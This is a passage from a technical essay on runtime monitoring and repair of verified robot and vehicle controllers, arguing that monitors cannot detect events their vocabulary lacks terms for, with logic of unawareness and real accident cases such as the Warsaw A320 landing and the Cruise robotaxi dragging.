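Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, carry out this kind of repair while a robot is working. Their vocabulary has a proposition for each pairing of an object with a region of the workspace, such as "the obstacle is in the walkway", and a term for each of the robot's skills, such as moving from one region to another by a certain route.

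In one paper's introductory example, a robot must travel from an assembly area to a loading area without entering a region that contains an obstacle. Its only skill takes it through an aisle. The obstacle starts in a parallel walkway, and the user has assumed it never moves. As the robot sets off, the obstacle moves into the aisle.

The software records which propositions were true before the change, which skill was running, and which propositions are true afterwards. It combines this record with each assumption and passes the result to Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that determines whether any assignment of values can make a formula true. The relevant assumption is

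□(obstacle in walkway → ○ obstacle in walkway)

where ○ means "at the next step". The record has the obstacle in the walkway before and in the aisle after, so no assignment satisfies both. Z3 reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, and the monitor flags the assumption as broken.

The software then replaces the broken assumption □ψ with □(ψ ∨ r), where r describes the recorded transition. For an assumption about the surroundings, r gives the value of every proposition and every skill. The revised assumption therefore lets the obstacle move from the walkway to the aisle only while the robot is in the assembly area using that particular skill, and the same move with the robot elsewhere would set off another alarm. For an assumption about what a skill does, r includes only the skills and the things that the robot controls, so the revised assumption applies more widely.

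Next, the software tries to synthesise a new controller that starts from the current situation and resumes the interrupted goal. If no controller exists, it looks for new skills. It repeatedly picks part of an existing skill at random and changes where that part begins or ends, until the task becomes possible. It then discards any new skills that the task doesn't need, and a motion planner works out how to perform the rest. In the example, the software proposes a route through the walkway, which is now empty. An earlier method by Wong and colleagues would have asked the user to assume that the obstacle keeps leaving the aisle, and the robot would have waited.

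Meng and Kress-Gazit tested the method on a Hello Robot Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm. The vocabulary covered ten regions and five objects, including the robot itself, and the robot began with eight skills. Its task was to carry a cup to a loading table whenever the cup was empty and to an assembly table whenever it was full. Three assumptions failed during a single run:

| What broke the assumption | Relaxing the assumption | Finding new skills | Synthesising the new controller |
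|---|---|---|---|
| A stone appeared on the table where the robot was going to put a block | 0.4 s | 16 s | 1.1 s |
| The full cup became empty while the robot was carrying it | 0.4 s | 10.7 s | 1.4 s |
| A cone moved into a region that both of the robot's routes crossed | 0.5 s | 95 s | 2.6 s |

The robot recovered each time: it put the block where the stone had been, took the empty cup back to the loading table, and drove around the cone. The random search does not always find the simplest answer. For the cup, one attempt proposed two new skills when one would have been enough, and another found the single skill but took 38 seconds.

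This was one run with three staged surprises, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does. The delays were harmless because the robot could stand still while the computer searched. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover almost two kilometres in the time the third repair took. *INPROVF* (2025), a follow-up, uses large language models for the repair.

Meng and Kress-Gazit identify two situations in which their method cannot recover. If the obstacle moves into the aisle when the robot is already there, the robot violates its safety requirement, and no new skill can undo that. If the robot's motors or position sensing are too unreliable to carry out a skill, changing the plan will not help.

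### Leaving unknown quantities in the proof

A proof that assumes less needs less repair. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps uncertain quantities in the proof as symbols and narrows their possible values while the machine runs.

One of their examples is a train whose real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield needs only bounds on them. If θ is at least θ_low and φ is at most φ_high, then full braking slows the train at a rate of at least θ_low·B − φ_high, and the invariant becomes

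x + v²/(2(θ_low·B − φ_high)) ≤ e

The earlier train has B equal to 1 and a speed of 40 metres per second. If the shield starts with cautious bounds of 0.7 for θ and 0.1 for φ, the guaranteed braking rate is only 0.6, so the shield requires 1,333 metres of clear track. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.8 and 0.05, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.75 and the requirement falls to 1,067 metres. On rails that were wet from the start and allow a rate of 0.8, the train needs 1,000 metres, so it is safe under either set of bounds.

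The measurements are noisy, so a bound can be wrong. The shield averages several measurements and adds a margin, which limits the probability of error to some small ε. It deducts each ε from a fixed safety budget, such as one in ten million for each training episode. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop changing. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most the total budget.

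The learner can decide when to spend the budget and which measurements to combine, but only before it sees the measured values. Otherwise it could take many measurements and keep only the favourable ones, which would make the probabilities meaningless.

The unknown can also be a function, such as the effect of a track's slope at each position. The designer must then assume a limit on how quickly the effect changes along the track. With that limit, a measurement at one place bounds the effect at nearby places, and the bound gets looser with distance.

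Feng and colleagues tested shields in four simulated case studies: two with trains, one with a robot looking for a bridge at night, and one with an aircraft avoiding another. The aircraft's adaptive shield treats the other plane as an adversary until observations show that it is following the standard avoidance rules. Without a shield, the learning aircraft averaged 987 crashes during training and 25 in tests afterwards. With the adaptive shield it had none. A shield with fixed bounds also prevented every crash, so the advantage of adapting was better performance. The aircraft scored 6.6 on the task with the adaptive shield, compared with 4.5 with the fixed shield and 6.7 with no shield.

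The absence of crashes confirms the theorem under the conditions it requires, namely that the environment behaves as the model describes for some fixed values of the unknowns. Suppose rain starts halfway through the train's journey and cuts the real braking rate to 0.6. The shield replaces a bound only with a tighter one, so it keeps relying on 0.75 and accepts 1,067 metres of clear track when the train needs 1,333.

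### Repairs written in the old terms

All these repairs depend on the vocabulary the designer chose at the start. If someone parks a trolley in the region where the cone caused trouble for the Stretch robot, the record is the same before and after the trolley arrives, because the vocabulary has no proposition for it. Z3 finds no broken assumption, the software has nothing to relax, and the robot drives towards the trolley. If the trolley blocks its way, the program keeps waiting for the skill to finish or for a proposition to change, and may wait forever.

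A cause that the vocabulary has no term for can also have an effect that the vocabulary does describe. If the robot slides on a patch of oil into the wrong region, the software can add a rule that the skill the robot was using sometimes ends there. But because the rule doesn't include the oil, the robot would still allow for the slide after someone cleaned the floor, and would not expect to slide if the oil spread to another region.

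The same limit applies to robust synthesis, which counts the steps at which A fails. An event that A cannot describe is not counted, so the bound on failures of G does not cover it. Georgescu and colleagues compare the strength of two assumptions only when both use the same variables. Feng and colleagues can narrow θ because the designer gave it a symbol. But a tree that falls across the line changes none of the shield's symbols, so the shield will let the train accelerate towards it. A fallback controller depends least on the vocabulary, because hard braking helps with a fallen tree as well as with a faulty command, but something in the vocabulary must still trigger it.

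## Why a monitor cannot report what its model has no terms for

Every repair an agent makes at run time begins with an alarm, which a monitor raises based on a trace. A short argument shows which events such a monitor can never report.

Let W be the set of possible histories, where a history is everything that has happened around the agent up to now, and let T be the set of traces. The abstraction map is a function α: W → T that takes each history to the trace that the software records. A monitor is a function m from traces to verdicts, such as "violation" and "no violation", so its verdict on a history w is m(α(w)). If two histories w and w′ have the same trace, then

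m(α(w)) = m(α(w′))

The proof uses only the fact that a function cannot give two outputs for one input. It therefore applies however the monitor works, whether it is a Prolog program that steps through states, an arithmetic formula from a theorem prover or a neural network trained on millions of traces. A monitor that estimates risk assigns both histories the same risk, and an agent that decides from the same events acts the same way in both.

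Suppose a history w contains an event that the model's vocabulary has no term for, and w′ is an ordinary history with the same trace. If the monitor raises no alarm on that trace, it misses the event when w occurs. If it does raise one, the alarm is false whenever w′ occurs. If the unnamed event accounts for one in a million of the histories behind the trace, 999,999 of every million alarms on that trace will be false.

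*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) builds the same limit into its definitions. A "perceptual operator" turns the state of the world into an observation, and world states that differ only outside the region the operator processes are indistinguishable.

A monitor that reads raw sensor data may be able to separate histories that look identical in the published events. This amounts to replacing α with a finer map, to which the same argument applies. Seshia and colleagues similarly suggest that a car should track more of its surroundings than its safety requirement mentions, such as traffic lights and other drivers' styles, and base its assumptions on this wider set of variables. Each added variable separates some histories that had the same trace, but the set of variables remains finite.

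The argument also limits what a specification can do. The substitute requirement that Seshia writes in terms of sensor readings has to imply the real one wherever the sensor model holds. If the modeller cannot list the environment's states, the sensor model is the set of all sequences of readings that the sensors could physically produce in some environment. If the car hits an undetected object in history w, and history w′ has the same readings on an empty road, the substitute must fail in w because the real requirement does. It must then fail in w′ too, because the readings are the same, which makes driving on an empty road a violation. To avoid this, the designer has to assume that w cannot happen. In Seshia's example of a car passing a line of slower ones, the assumption that the laser scanner covers the whole scene rules out histories like w.

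### A load falls off a lorry

Suppose a load slides off the lorry in front of the cruise-control car. None of the ten events describes a load, so the outcome depends on how the abstraction engine computes `safe`.

If the engine withdraws `safe` for any solid object, as it might for a deer, the software handles the load with a term it already has. The trace is the same as if the lorry had braked hard, so the monitor reports nothing and the agent brakes, which is the right response.

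However, the agent's later behaviour is also suited to a lorry. Once the car has lost the belief `safe`, the code makes it wait for that belief to return before it tries again to reach the speed limit. A lorry usually drives on, but a load stays where it is, so the car stops in a motorway lane and waits. The guarantee still holds, because the agent goes on believing that it is braking.

Absorption can also assign an event to the wrong term. If a bottle rolls onto the accelerator pedal, the engine publishes `driver_accelerates`. On a clear road this breaks neither constraint, and the agent accelerates as if the driver had asked it to. The agent's plan for holding its speed at the limit applies only when the driver is not accelerating, so as the code is written, the agent would not switch to that plan when the car reached the limit.

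If the engine computes `safe` only from the positions and speeds of vehicles, it may drop the event. The lorry drives on, the gap to it stays the same, and the engine publishes nothing. The trace is the same as for an empty road, and the car drives into the load without braking.

A dropped event may still cause an alarm later if it changes the named variables in a way that an assumption forbids. The monitor then reports a broken assumption, though not always in time.

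### How late the alarm comes

Suppose the engine tracks only vehicles, and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop. The load comes to rest 60 metres ahead. The driver has not noticed it and is pressing the accelerator. The car must start braking within one second to stop in time.

After two and a half seconds, the lorry driver looks in the mirror and brakes. The engine withdraws `safe` because the lorry is slowing down. `driver_accelerates` is still present, so the monitor reports a violation. The car is now 10 metres from the load and will hit it at about 17 metres per second even if it brakes immediately.

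The alarm is correct, but it concerns the lorry and the accelerator pedal. An engineer who read the log would find a record of the driver accelerating in unsafe conditions and no mention of a load. The monitor raised the alarm only because the driver happened to be accelerating. If the driver's foot had been off the pedal, withdrawing `safe` would have broken no constraint and the monitor would have reported nothing.

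Such an alarm helps only if the trace contradicts an assumption soon enough after the event to leave time to respond. Seshia requires that an assumption fail well before the guarantee does, so that the car has time to move to a more cautious mode. In the version of his method that synthesises controllers, the designer sets a minimum warning time, which an algorithm can enforce for violations that the model describes. The algorithm cannot enforce it for the load, because the delay before the alarm depended on when the lorry driver looked in the mirror, and the model has no term for the mirror.

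An event the model has no term for shows up sooner when the model's assumptions rule out more. The energy condition for the bouncing ball fixes an exact relation between height and velocity. If someone taps the ball in mid-air, the next reading violates that condition, even though the model has no term for a hand. By contrast, the cruise-control model with all sixteen combinations lets any set of beliefs follow any other, so no event can contradict it.

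A proof with fewer assumptions covers more situations, but it leaves the monitor less to check, so events the model has no terms for are more likely to pass without an alarm. The proof for the original cruise-control agent needed neither constraint. The designer could delete both without weakening the proof, but the monitor would then have no chance of reacting to the load. If the designer kept them only as detectors, many of the alarms would be meaningless, because ordinary driving also breaks the constraints.

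### What the filter operator discards

A monitor can also ignore an event that does have a name. Each constraint in the cruise-control specification concerns only a few events and would get stuck on any other. The compiler therefore wraps each constraint in a *filter*, which has the notation ϑ≫τ, where ϑ is a set of events and τ is the trace expression for the constraint. Two rules govern it:

- If the next event is in ϑ, τ must have a transition for it, and the monitor takes that transition.
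- If the next event is not in ϑ, the monitor accepts it and τ stays in the same state.

Each constraint's verdict therefore depends only on the part of the trace that remains after the filter deletes every event outside ϑ. The filter acts as a second abstraction map, from traces to shorter traces. By the same argument, a constraint gives the same verdict on any two traces that differ only in deleted events.

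In the cruise-control monitor, one filter passes the events for `safe` and `driver_accelerates`, and the other passes the events for `driver_accelerates` and `at_speed_limit`. Neither passes `driver_brakes`, so if a driver presses both pedals at once, neither constraint responds to the brake. Ferrando and colleagues mention this behaviour as something a modeller might assume never happens, but their specification has no constraint that rules it out, even though its vocabulary can express the behaviour.

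The generated monitor also has an unfiltered part, which lists every declared belief and action and requires each event to match an entry. If an engineer upgraded the abstraction engine to publish a new event, `object_on_road`, but forgot to update the specification, both filters would discard the event, but the monitor would still report an error because the list has no entry for it. Read literally, the published trace expression would also reject the agent's own action for maintaining speed, which is not listed.

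The list is a useful safeguard when two pieces of software get out of sync, but it can catch only unknown messages. If no component recognises the load, no message about it reaches the monitor.

### Rowing boats and the meaning of `safe`

The AI researcher John McCarthy called this difficulty the *qualification problem*. His example in *Circumscription* (1980) is the rule that a person can cross a river in a rowing boat. The rule holds only if the oars and rowlocks are present, intact and the right size for each other. However many conditions the rule lists, someone can think of another, and a rule that listed them all would be almost impossible to apply.

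The same weakness affects the rover's assumption that a command to open the mast leads to the belief that the mast is open. It can fail because the hinge jams, because the battery is flat, or for a reason nobody has thought of.

McCarthy's solution, circumscription, is a form of reasoning in which a program concludes that the only things with a certain property are those it can show to have it. If its stated facts don't imply that an oar is broken, the program concludes that the oars are fine, and it withdraws that conclusion if it learns otherwise. He later grouped the exceptions under a single predicate, "abnormal". The rover's rule would then be that the command opens the mast unless something is abnormal.

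This makes the rule short and plausible, and lets a program act without checking an endless list. But it does not help a monitor, because the assumption "nothing is abnormal" covers every unnamed event. No trace can contradict that assumption until someone writes rules specifying which recorded events count as abnormal, and writing those rules means writing the list that the assumption was meant to avoid.

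Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson approached the problem through requirements engineering, the study of how to establish what software should do. In *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), they ask engineers to ground every term of a requirement in the world outside the machine. Engineers give some terms a *designation*, an informal description that lets a person recognise the thing meant, and define the other terms from these. The engineers must then show that the machine's specification, together with stated facts about its surroundings, implies the requirement.

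The cruise-control specification has no designation for `safe`. One candidate is "the car could stop before reaching the vehicle ahead". A reviewer can see that this does not cover a fallen load. Another is "the car could stop before reaching anything solid in its lane". This covers the load, but the designer must then state, as a fact about the surroundings, that the engine withdraws `safe` for every solid object that comes too close.

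No run-time monitor that reads the ten events can check that statement, but testers can, by putting objects on a track. With the designation, the doubt is about a sentence that people can examine instead of a rule hidden in the software. The designation still relies on someone thinking of solid objects.

### Why an agent that knows its state space cannot be unaware

Economists have tried to describe overlooking a possibility formally. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of someone who signs a contract to build a house without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid the planned driveway. This person does not know about the regulation, and it would be absurd to say they know that they don't know about it.

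The standard model of knowledge has a set Ω of states, and an event is a subset of Ω. In each state ω, the agent considers a set of states P(ω) possible, and it knows an event E if P(ω) is a subset of E. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E.

Dekel and colleagues use a Sherlock Holmes story to illustrate a tempting way to represent unawareness. A dog will bark if a person breaks in, and a cat will howl if a strange dog does. The three states are a (human intruder), b (dog intruder) and c (no intruder). One night there is silence. Holmes concludes that nobody came, but Watson sees no significance in the silence and still considers all three states possible, so P(c) = {a, b, c}. In state c, Watson does not know that there was a human intruder. He also does not know that he does not know this, because he has not ruled out a, the only state in which he would know of a human intruder.

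This looks like unawareness, but Dekel and colleagues argue that unawareness should meet three conditions:

- *Plausibility:* an agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they do not know it.
- *KU introspection:* an agent never knows that they are unaware of a particular event E.
- *AU introspection:* an agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Watson fails the last of these. If unawareness means a lack of knowledge at every level, then in state c he is unaware of the human intruder but not unaware of being unaware of the intruder.

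Dekel and colleagues then prove that no agent in a standard model can meet all three conditions and be unaware of anything. Write U(E) for the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E. By AU introspection, an agent who is unaware of E is unaware of U(E) too. By plausibility, that agent does not know that they do not know U(E). By KU introspection, the agent never knows U(E), so the event "the agent does not know U(E)" is true in every state. It is Ω itself. In symbols:

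U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω)

An agent who is unaware of E therefore does not know Ω. But P(ω) always lies inside Ω, so in a standard model every agent knows Ω in every state. Hence U(E) is empty.

Allowing the agent not to know Ω does not fix the model. If the agent still knows whatever follows from a known event, an agent unaware of even one event knows nothing. Even if the model requires only that the agent know the trivial truths about any event it is aware of, an agent unaware of one event is unaware of every event.

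Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using each state as both the analyst's and the agent's description of how the world might be. If the agent is unaware of a possibility, its states should be less complete than the analyst's. They sketch a model with a function from real states to subjective ones. A statement can be neither true nor false in a subjective state, in which case the agent is unaware of it.

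That function plays the same role as the abstraction map. It maps each history in which a load lies on the road to a state that contains only the cruise-control agent's four beliefs, where "there is a load on the road" is neither true nor false. The model checker explores only these reduced states.

Not everyone accepts the impossibility result. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, point out that the proof imposes the three conditions in every state of the model. But some states are there only to represent what the agent considers possible. Dekel and colleagues let ordinary logic fail in such states, and Fritz and Lederman see no reason why the three conditions should not fail there instead. They construct a standard model with three states, only one of which is meant to describe reality. In that state, the conditions hold and the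 agent is unaware of something. Another proposal, in *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024), keeps unawareness within the standard model by changing the definition of knowledge.

For a verifier, the more useful part of Fritz and Lederman's work is its distinction between three senses of "unaware". An agent may not be attending to something, may lack the concepts to think of it, or may be unable to process it. All three have counterparts in a verified system. The filters on the cruise-control constraints ignore `driver_brakes`. The vocabulary has no term for a load. The model checker had every term it needed for the unconstrained rover but ran out of memory. An engineer can fix inattention by editing a filter and may fix a processing problem with a faster computer, but a missing concept requires a new term, and usually a new sensor or classifier to supply it.

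*A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) describes unawareness in language close to that of the indistinguishability argument. It treats awareness of an event as awareness of a distinction between possibilities. A missing term is then a distinction between histories that the abstraction map does not preserve.

### Knowing that something is missing

People often know that they are overlooking something without knowing what it is. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, give the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows that the specialist is aware of something that would help the patient, but the doctor cannot name it, because naming it would require being aware of it.

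The logic that Halpern and Rêgo devised for such cases gives each agent a set of formulas of which it is aware. An agent *explicitly knows* a formula if the formula is true in every state that the agent considers possible and the agent is aware of it. With A for "is aware of" and X for "explicitly knows", the formula

X(∃x ¬Ax)

means that the agent explicitly knows that there is some x of which it is not aware. This can be true even if there is no particular x that the agent knows it is unaware of. That stronger claim would be ∃x X(¬Ax), with the quantifier outside.

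Fritz and Lederman use a model with four states to show that an agent can know she is unaware of something without knowing of any particular event that she is unaware of it. In state 1, she considers all four states possible and cannot distinguish states 2, 3 and 4 from one another. In state 2, she can tell state 2 apart from the others but cannot distinguish 3 from 4, and states 3 and 4 follow the same pattern. In every state there is some distinction she cannot make, so in state 1 she knows that she is unaware of something. But for each event, she is aware of it in at least one state she considers possible, so she does not know that she is unaware of it.

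These logics describe an agent's gap from the position of someone who does not share it. In one of Halpern and Rêgo's examples, an investor knows that his broker is aware of something the investor is not aware of, namely that Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings. The modeller has already put a symbol for this, q, in the language, and the quantifier ranges only over formulas of that language. When a designer writes a cruise-control vocabulary without a term for fallen loads, no one is there to supply a larger vocabulary that includes one.

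The designer is more like an agent who is unsure whether its vocabulary is missing anything. Halpern and Rêgo acknowledge in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009) that the original logic could not represent this uncertainty. The revised logic allows each possible world to have a different language, so an agent can consider it possible that its vocabulary is complete and also possible that it is not.

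Automated checking of such statements also has limits. Halpern and Rêgo prove that no program can decide, for every formula of their original logic, whether it is valid. The quantifier-free version of Fritz and Lederman's logic of knowledge and awareness is decidable, but it cannot express "there is something of which the agent is unaware".

Knowing about the gap helps the family doctor, who can refer the patient to a specialist with the missing knowledge. The cruise-control car can similarly hand control to the driver, who may be able to see the load, but it must also know when to do so. The statement "There is something that my vocabulary has no term for" is true of the car at every moment, even when the road is empty. Because it is true on every trace, it gives a monitor no reason to raise an alarm on one trace rather than another. If the car handed over control whenever the statement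 was true, the driver would always be in control.

After deployment, engineers can gather evidence that a vocabulary is incomplete by investigating each alarm and counting those that no term explains. A growing count suggests that the designers left out something that matters. The count is an underestimate because it includes only the unnamed events that broke an assumption. For example, a load that the engine dropped from the trace and the car happened to miss would leave nothing in the log.

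Knowing that the vocabulary is incomplete is therefore mostly useful to a verifier before the car sets off, when the designer can limit the car to certain roads, lower its speed, keep a driver in the seat or choose coarser terms that cover more objects. The logic doesn't determine how much caution is enough, so the designer still has to decide.

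## Real failures of each kind

Accident reports and recall filings give enough detail to test the distinction on machines that failed in use. The machines don't have to be verified ones, since any machine that acts on a fixed set of terms can meet either kind of novelty. Real failures are harder to sort into the two kinds than the worked examples.

### A pickup truck towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup was badly hitched and sat at an angle across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. A driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Neither taxi had a passenger, and nobody was hurt.

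Waymo (2024), in *Voluntary recall of our previous software*, traced the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles, which led its software to predict the pickup's motion wrongly. The company did not spell out the rule behind the prediction. A natural guess is that the software expected a vehicle to travel roughly along the line it points, forwards or in reverse. As an assumption, that would be

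□(angle between the vehicle's axis and its direction of travel ≤ δ)

for some small δ. The pickup broke it for as long as the tow lasted. A self-driving car measures everything in this formula, so on this reading the pickup is a broken assumption. It belongs with what Seshia calls uncertainty about dynamics.

A monitor could have compared each predicted position with the position measured a moment later. For ordinary traffic the errors would point in different directions, but for the pickup they would have kept pointing in the same direction. Insurance Journal (2024), drawing on Waymo's recall filing, reported that both collisions happened at low relative speeds. This suggests that the taxis may have had the pickup in view long enough to collect this evidence.

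A human driver would explain the scene by saying that the pickup was being towed. Software with a term for the relation between a tow truck and its load could predict that the pickup would follow the truck, so the taxi's model may also have lacked a term. The taxi needed that term to make a better prediction, but not to detect that its existing one was failing.

### Moonrise at Thule

No such evidence was available at Thule, Greenland, on 5 October 1960, when an American missile-warning radar misidentified the rising moon as a missile attack. The philosopher of computing Brian Cantwell Smith discussed the incident in his 1985 talk *The Limits of Correctness* as an example of the gap between a model and the world.

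The story mostly circulates in retellings, so its details may be unreliable. Simon Rae (2024), who had told it on and off for nearly 50 years, recounted it on the Humanist Discussion Group, an academic mailing list. In his version, only the realisation that nobody had programmed in the rising of the moon prevented a call to the President.

A radar could make this mistake by timing an echo from the wrong pulse. A radio pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and return, but a simple radar measures distance by timing each echo from its most recent pulse. If it sends 25 pulses a second, the moon's echo arrives about 64 pulses late, and the radar reports an object less than 6,000 kilometres away. This may not be exactly what happened at Thule, but the designers built the system to report a large object coming over the horizon within missile range.

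The model therefore had no term for the moon. Of the three possible outcomes for an event without a term, this was absorption into the wrong term. The tracks contradicted no assumption about missiles, so a monitor that read only the tracks could not have found the error. People found it because they knew about the moon. The designers knew about it too and could have looked up the time of moonrise for any day, but they had left the moon off the list.

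### An aircraft that had not landed

At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320's software had the right term, "on the ground", but gave it the wrong value. An airliner slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, thrust reversers (which redirect engine thrust forwards) and ground spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels). Deploying the reversers or full spoilers in the air could cause a crash, so the A320's software keeps them locked until it computes that the aircraft is on the ground.

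Poland's Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw (1994), in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw*, set out the condition for the spoilers. Writing L and R for the left and right main landing gear, it is

(load_L ≥ 6,300 kg ∧ load_R ≥ 6,300 kg) ∨ (wheel speed_L > 72 knots ∧ wheel speed_R > 72 knots)

The reversers depend only on the two loads, and the crew cannot override either lock. The commission gives inconsistent accounts of the wheel brakes, which depend on the 72-knot wheel speed in its history of the flight but on a different reference speed in its description of the system.

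Lufthansa flight 2904 landed on 14 September 1993 in heavy rain, as a storm front crossed the airport. The crew had added speed because of wind shear warnings and banked right to counter a crosswind. The right landing gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The left gear did not register the required load until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In between, the aircraft was fast enough for its wings to carry much of its weight. Water on a runway can also stop wheels from spinning up, and the commission thought the tyres had probably been sliding on it from the start. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, found that they did not work, and asked his colleague to help.

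The aircraft ran off the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

By a rough estimate, the delay left the aircraft too little runway to stop. Over the whole rollout, it slowed at an average of about 2.1 metres per second squared. At that rate, it would have needed about 1,800 metres to stop from its speed at first contact, 87 metres per second, and it had 2,030 metres of runway left. When the left gear registered, it still needed about 1,500 metres and had 1,275. The estimate is rough because braking on a wet runway does not slow an aircraft evenly.

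For those nine seconds, the software computed "on the ground" as false. The failed assumption was that an aircraft that has landed either loads both struts or spins both wheels. As with `safe` in the cruise-control car, the software represents landing only by its own computed value, so in its terms the assumption reduces to "if the condition holds, the condition holds". This is a failure of the abstraction map. An engineer with an independent notion of landing would call it a broken assumption, but the software has no term for the difference between an aircraft that has landed and one that has landed and meets the condition.

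Other instruments on board registered the difference. The flight recorder logged a height of zero in eight of the nine one-second readings between the right gear's contact and the left's, and the nose wheel on the runway six seconds before the left gear. A monitor that compared those readings with "not on the ground" would have found a conflict, because it would have had a second source for the same term. The conflict still would not have shown what to do, because an aircraft touching the runway with one wheel might be about to lift off again, and the commission called the first contact partly accidental.

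The landing also broke an ordinary assumption. The aircraft's tailwind limit was 10 knots, and the tailwind at first contact was 18 knots. A cockpit display showed the wind throughout the approach, and the crew discussed its changes but did not act on them. A program that compared the displayed wind with the limit could have raised an alarm before touchdown, in time for the crew to abandon the landing. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and listed the braking logic among the factors that affected their actions.

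### A collision recorded on the wrong side

The Warsaw software had too little evidence to give its term the right value. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco received some misleading evidence and then encountered a situation for which its collision software had no term.

A human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing against the signal and threw her into the next lane, in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. It then drove forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. In a root-cause analysis released by Cruise (2024), the engineering consultancy Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault had contributed.

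Cruise's collision software sorted whatever the car had hit into two classes: motor vehicles and other large objects, or vulnerable road users and other small objects. It also classified the point of impact as front, rear, left side or right side. Any object it could not classify counted as a vulnerable road user. A frontal impact with a vulnerable road user should have led to an emergency stop. After a side impact, the car would instead try to pull over into the outermost lane.

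The pedestrian was in front of the car, but the software recorded a side impact. Just before the collision, the laser scanners detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map led the software to reject the spot as a place to stop. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

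Up to this point the failure resembles the one in Warsaw. The vocabulary included "front", which was correct, but the abstraction map output "side". A moment later the woman was beneath the car, which none of the four positions describes. If the software had recorded "front", the missing term would have done no harm, because the car would have stayed put. Because it recorded "side", the car pulled over, which is safe only if nobody is underneath.

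Her body resisted the car's motion, so one rear wheel turned out of step with the others. This mismatch triggered a degraded state meant for malfunctions, but only 5.8 seconds after the impact. By then the car had been moving again for about four seconds, and it took another three to stop. Without this response, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

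Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also pointed out that the robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. Nearly five seconds before it hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the software compared those paths only with the robotaxi's own planned route. It had terms for the pedestrian, the Nissan and where each was going, but apparently none for the two colliding.

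After the Nissan hit her, the tracking became intermittent and then lost her altogether. Koopman thought it inappropriate for the software to "forget" a person whom a vehicle had just struck a few feet away. His point suggests an assumption, expressible in the existing vocabulary, that a pedestrian close to the car does not vanish from one moment to the next. A monitor for that would raise many false alarms, since people walk behind parked vans all the time. The false alarms would matter much less if the monitor were used only after a collision, to keep the car still. Koopman quotes the company's own investigation, in which Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

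The software had stopped recognising a pedestrian, but its coarser term for something occupying the road ahead still applied, so it braked. The command came a quarter of a second before impact and reduced the speed by only half a mile per hour. Exponent calculated that braking would have had to begin 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid her entirely.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's taxis have a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a car sometimes requests human confirmation of its choice before it proceeds. So many requests came at once that they piled up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Cars stopped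 where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and Waymo suspended the service until the next evening (Fortune, *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout*, 2025).

The power cut broke an assumption about the whole fleet, that requests come in slowly enough for the staff to answer them. No single junction presented anything new to the software. Suppose, for illustration, that a car asks for help at one dark signal in a hundred. If the fleet meets ten dark signals on an ordinary day, it sends one request every ten days on average. If it meets 7,000 in one day, it sends about 70, most of them from the same few districts. The staffing would have been adequate if signals failed independently, but a power cut makes them fail together.

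For Waymo's operations centre, the power cut broke an assumption that was easy to monitor, because the centre could count its own queue. Each car seems to have encountered the power cut as a series of separate dark signals, with little or no information that the whole district was out. The car's model had no term for a regional power cut. The power cut was a different kind of novelty for the fleet than for the car because the two have different vocabularies.

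### What the developers changed

Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that Waymo was rolling out an update to give its cars more context about region-wide power cuts. The update added a term to the cars' model, or at least more information, so a car can treat a dark signal as one of hundreds rather than as a single broken light.

The public record does not show what kind of change Waymo made after its collisions with the towed pickup. Waymo began updating its software nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2024), listed 444 affected units and described the problem as inaccurate prediction of a towed vehicle's movement. The cause field in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* contains only "NR". Either a new term for towed vehicles or a weaker assumption about how any vehicle might move would fit this description.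 A term for towing would help with tow trucks. A weaker assumption would also help with a car sliding sideways on ice, but it would cause more braking for vehicles that pose no threat.

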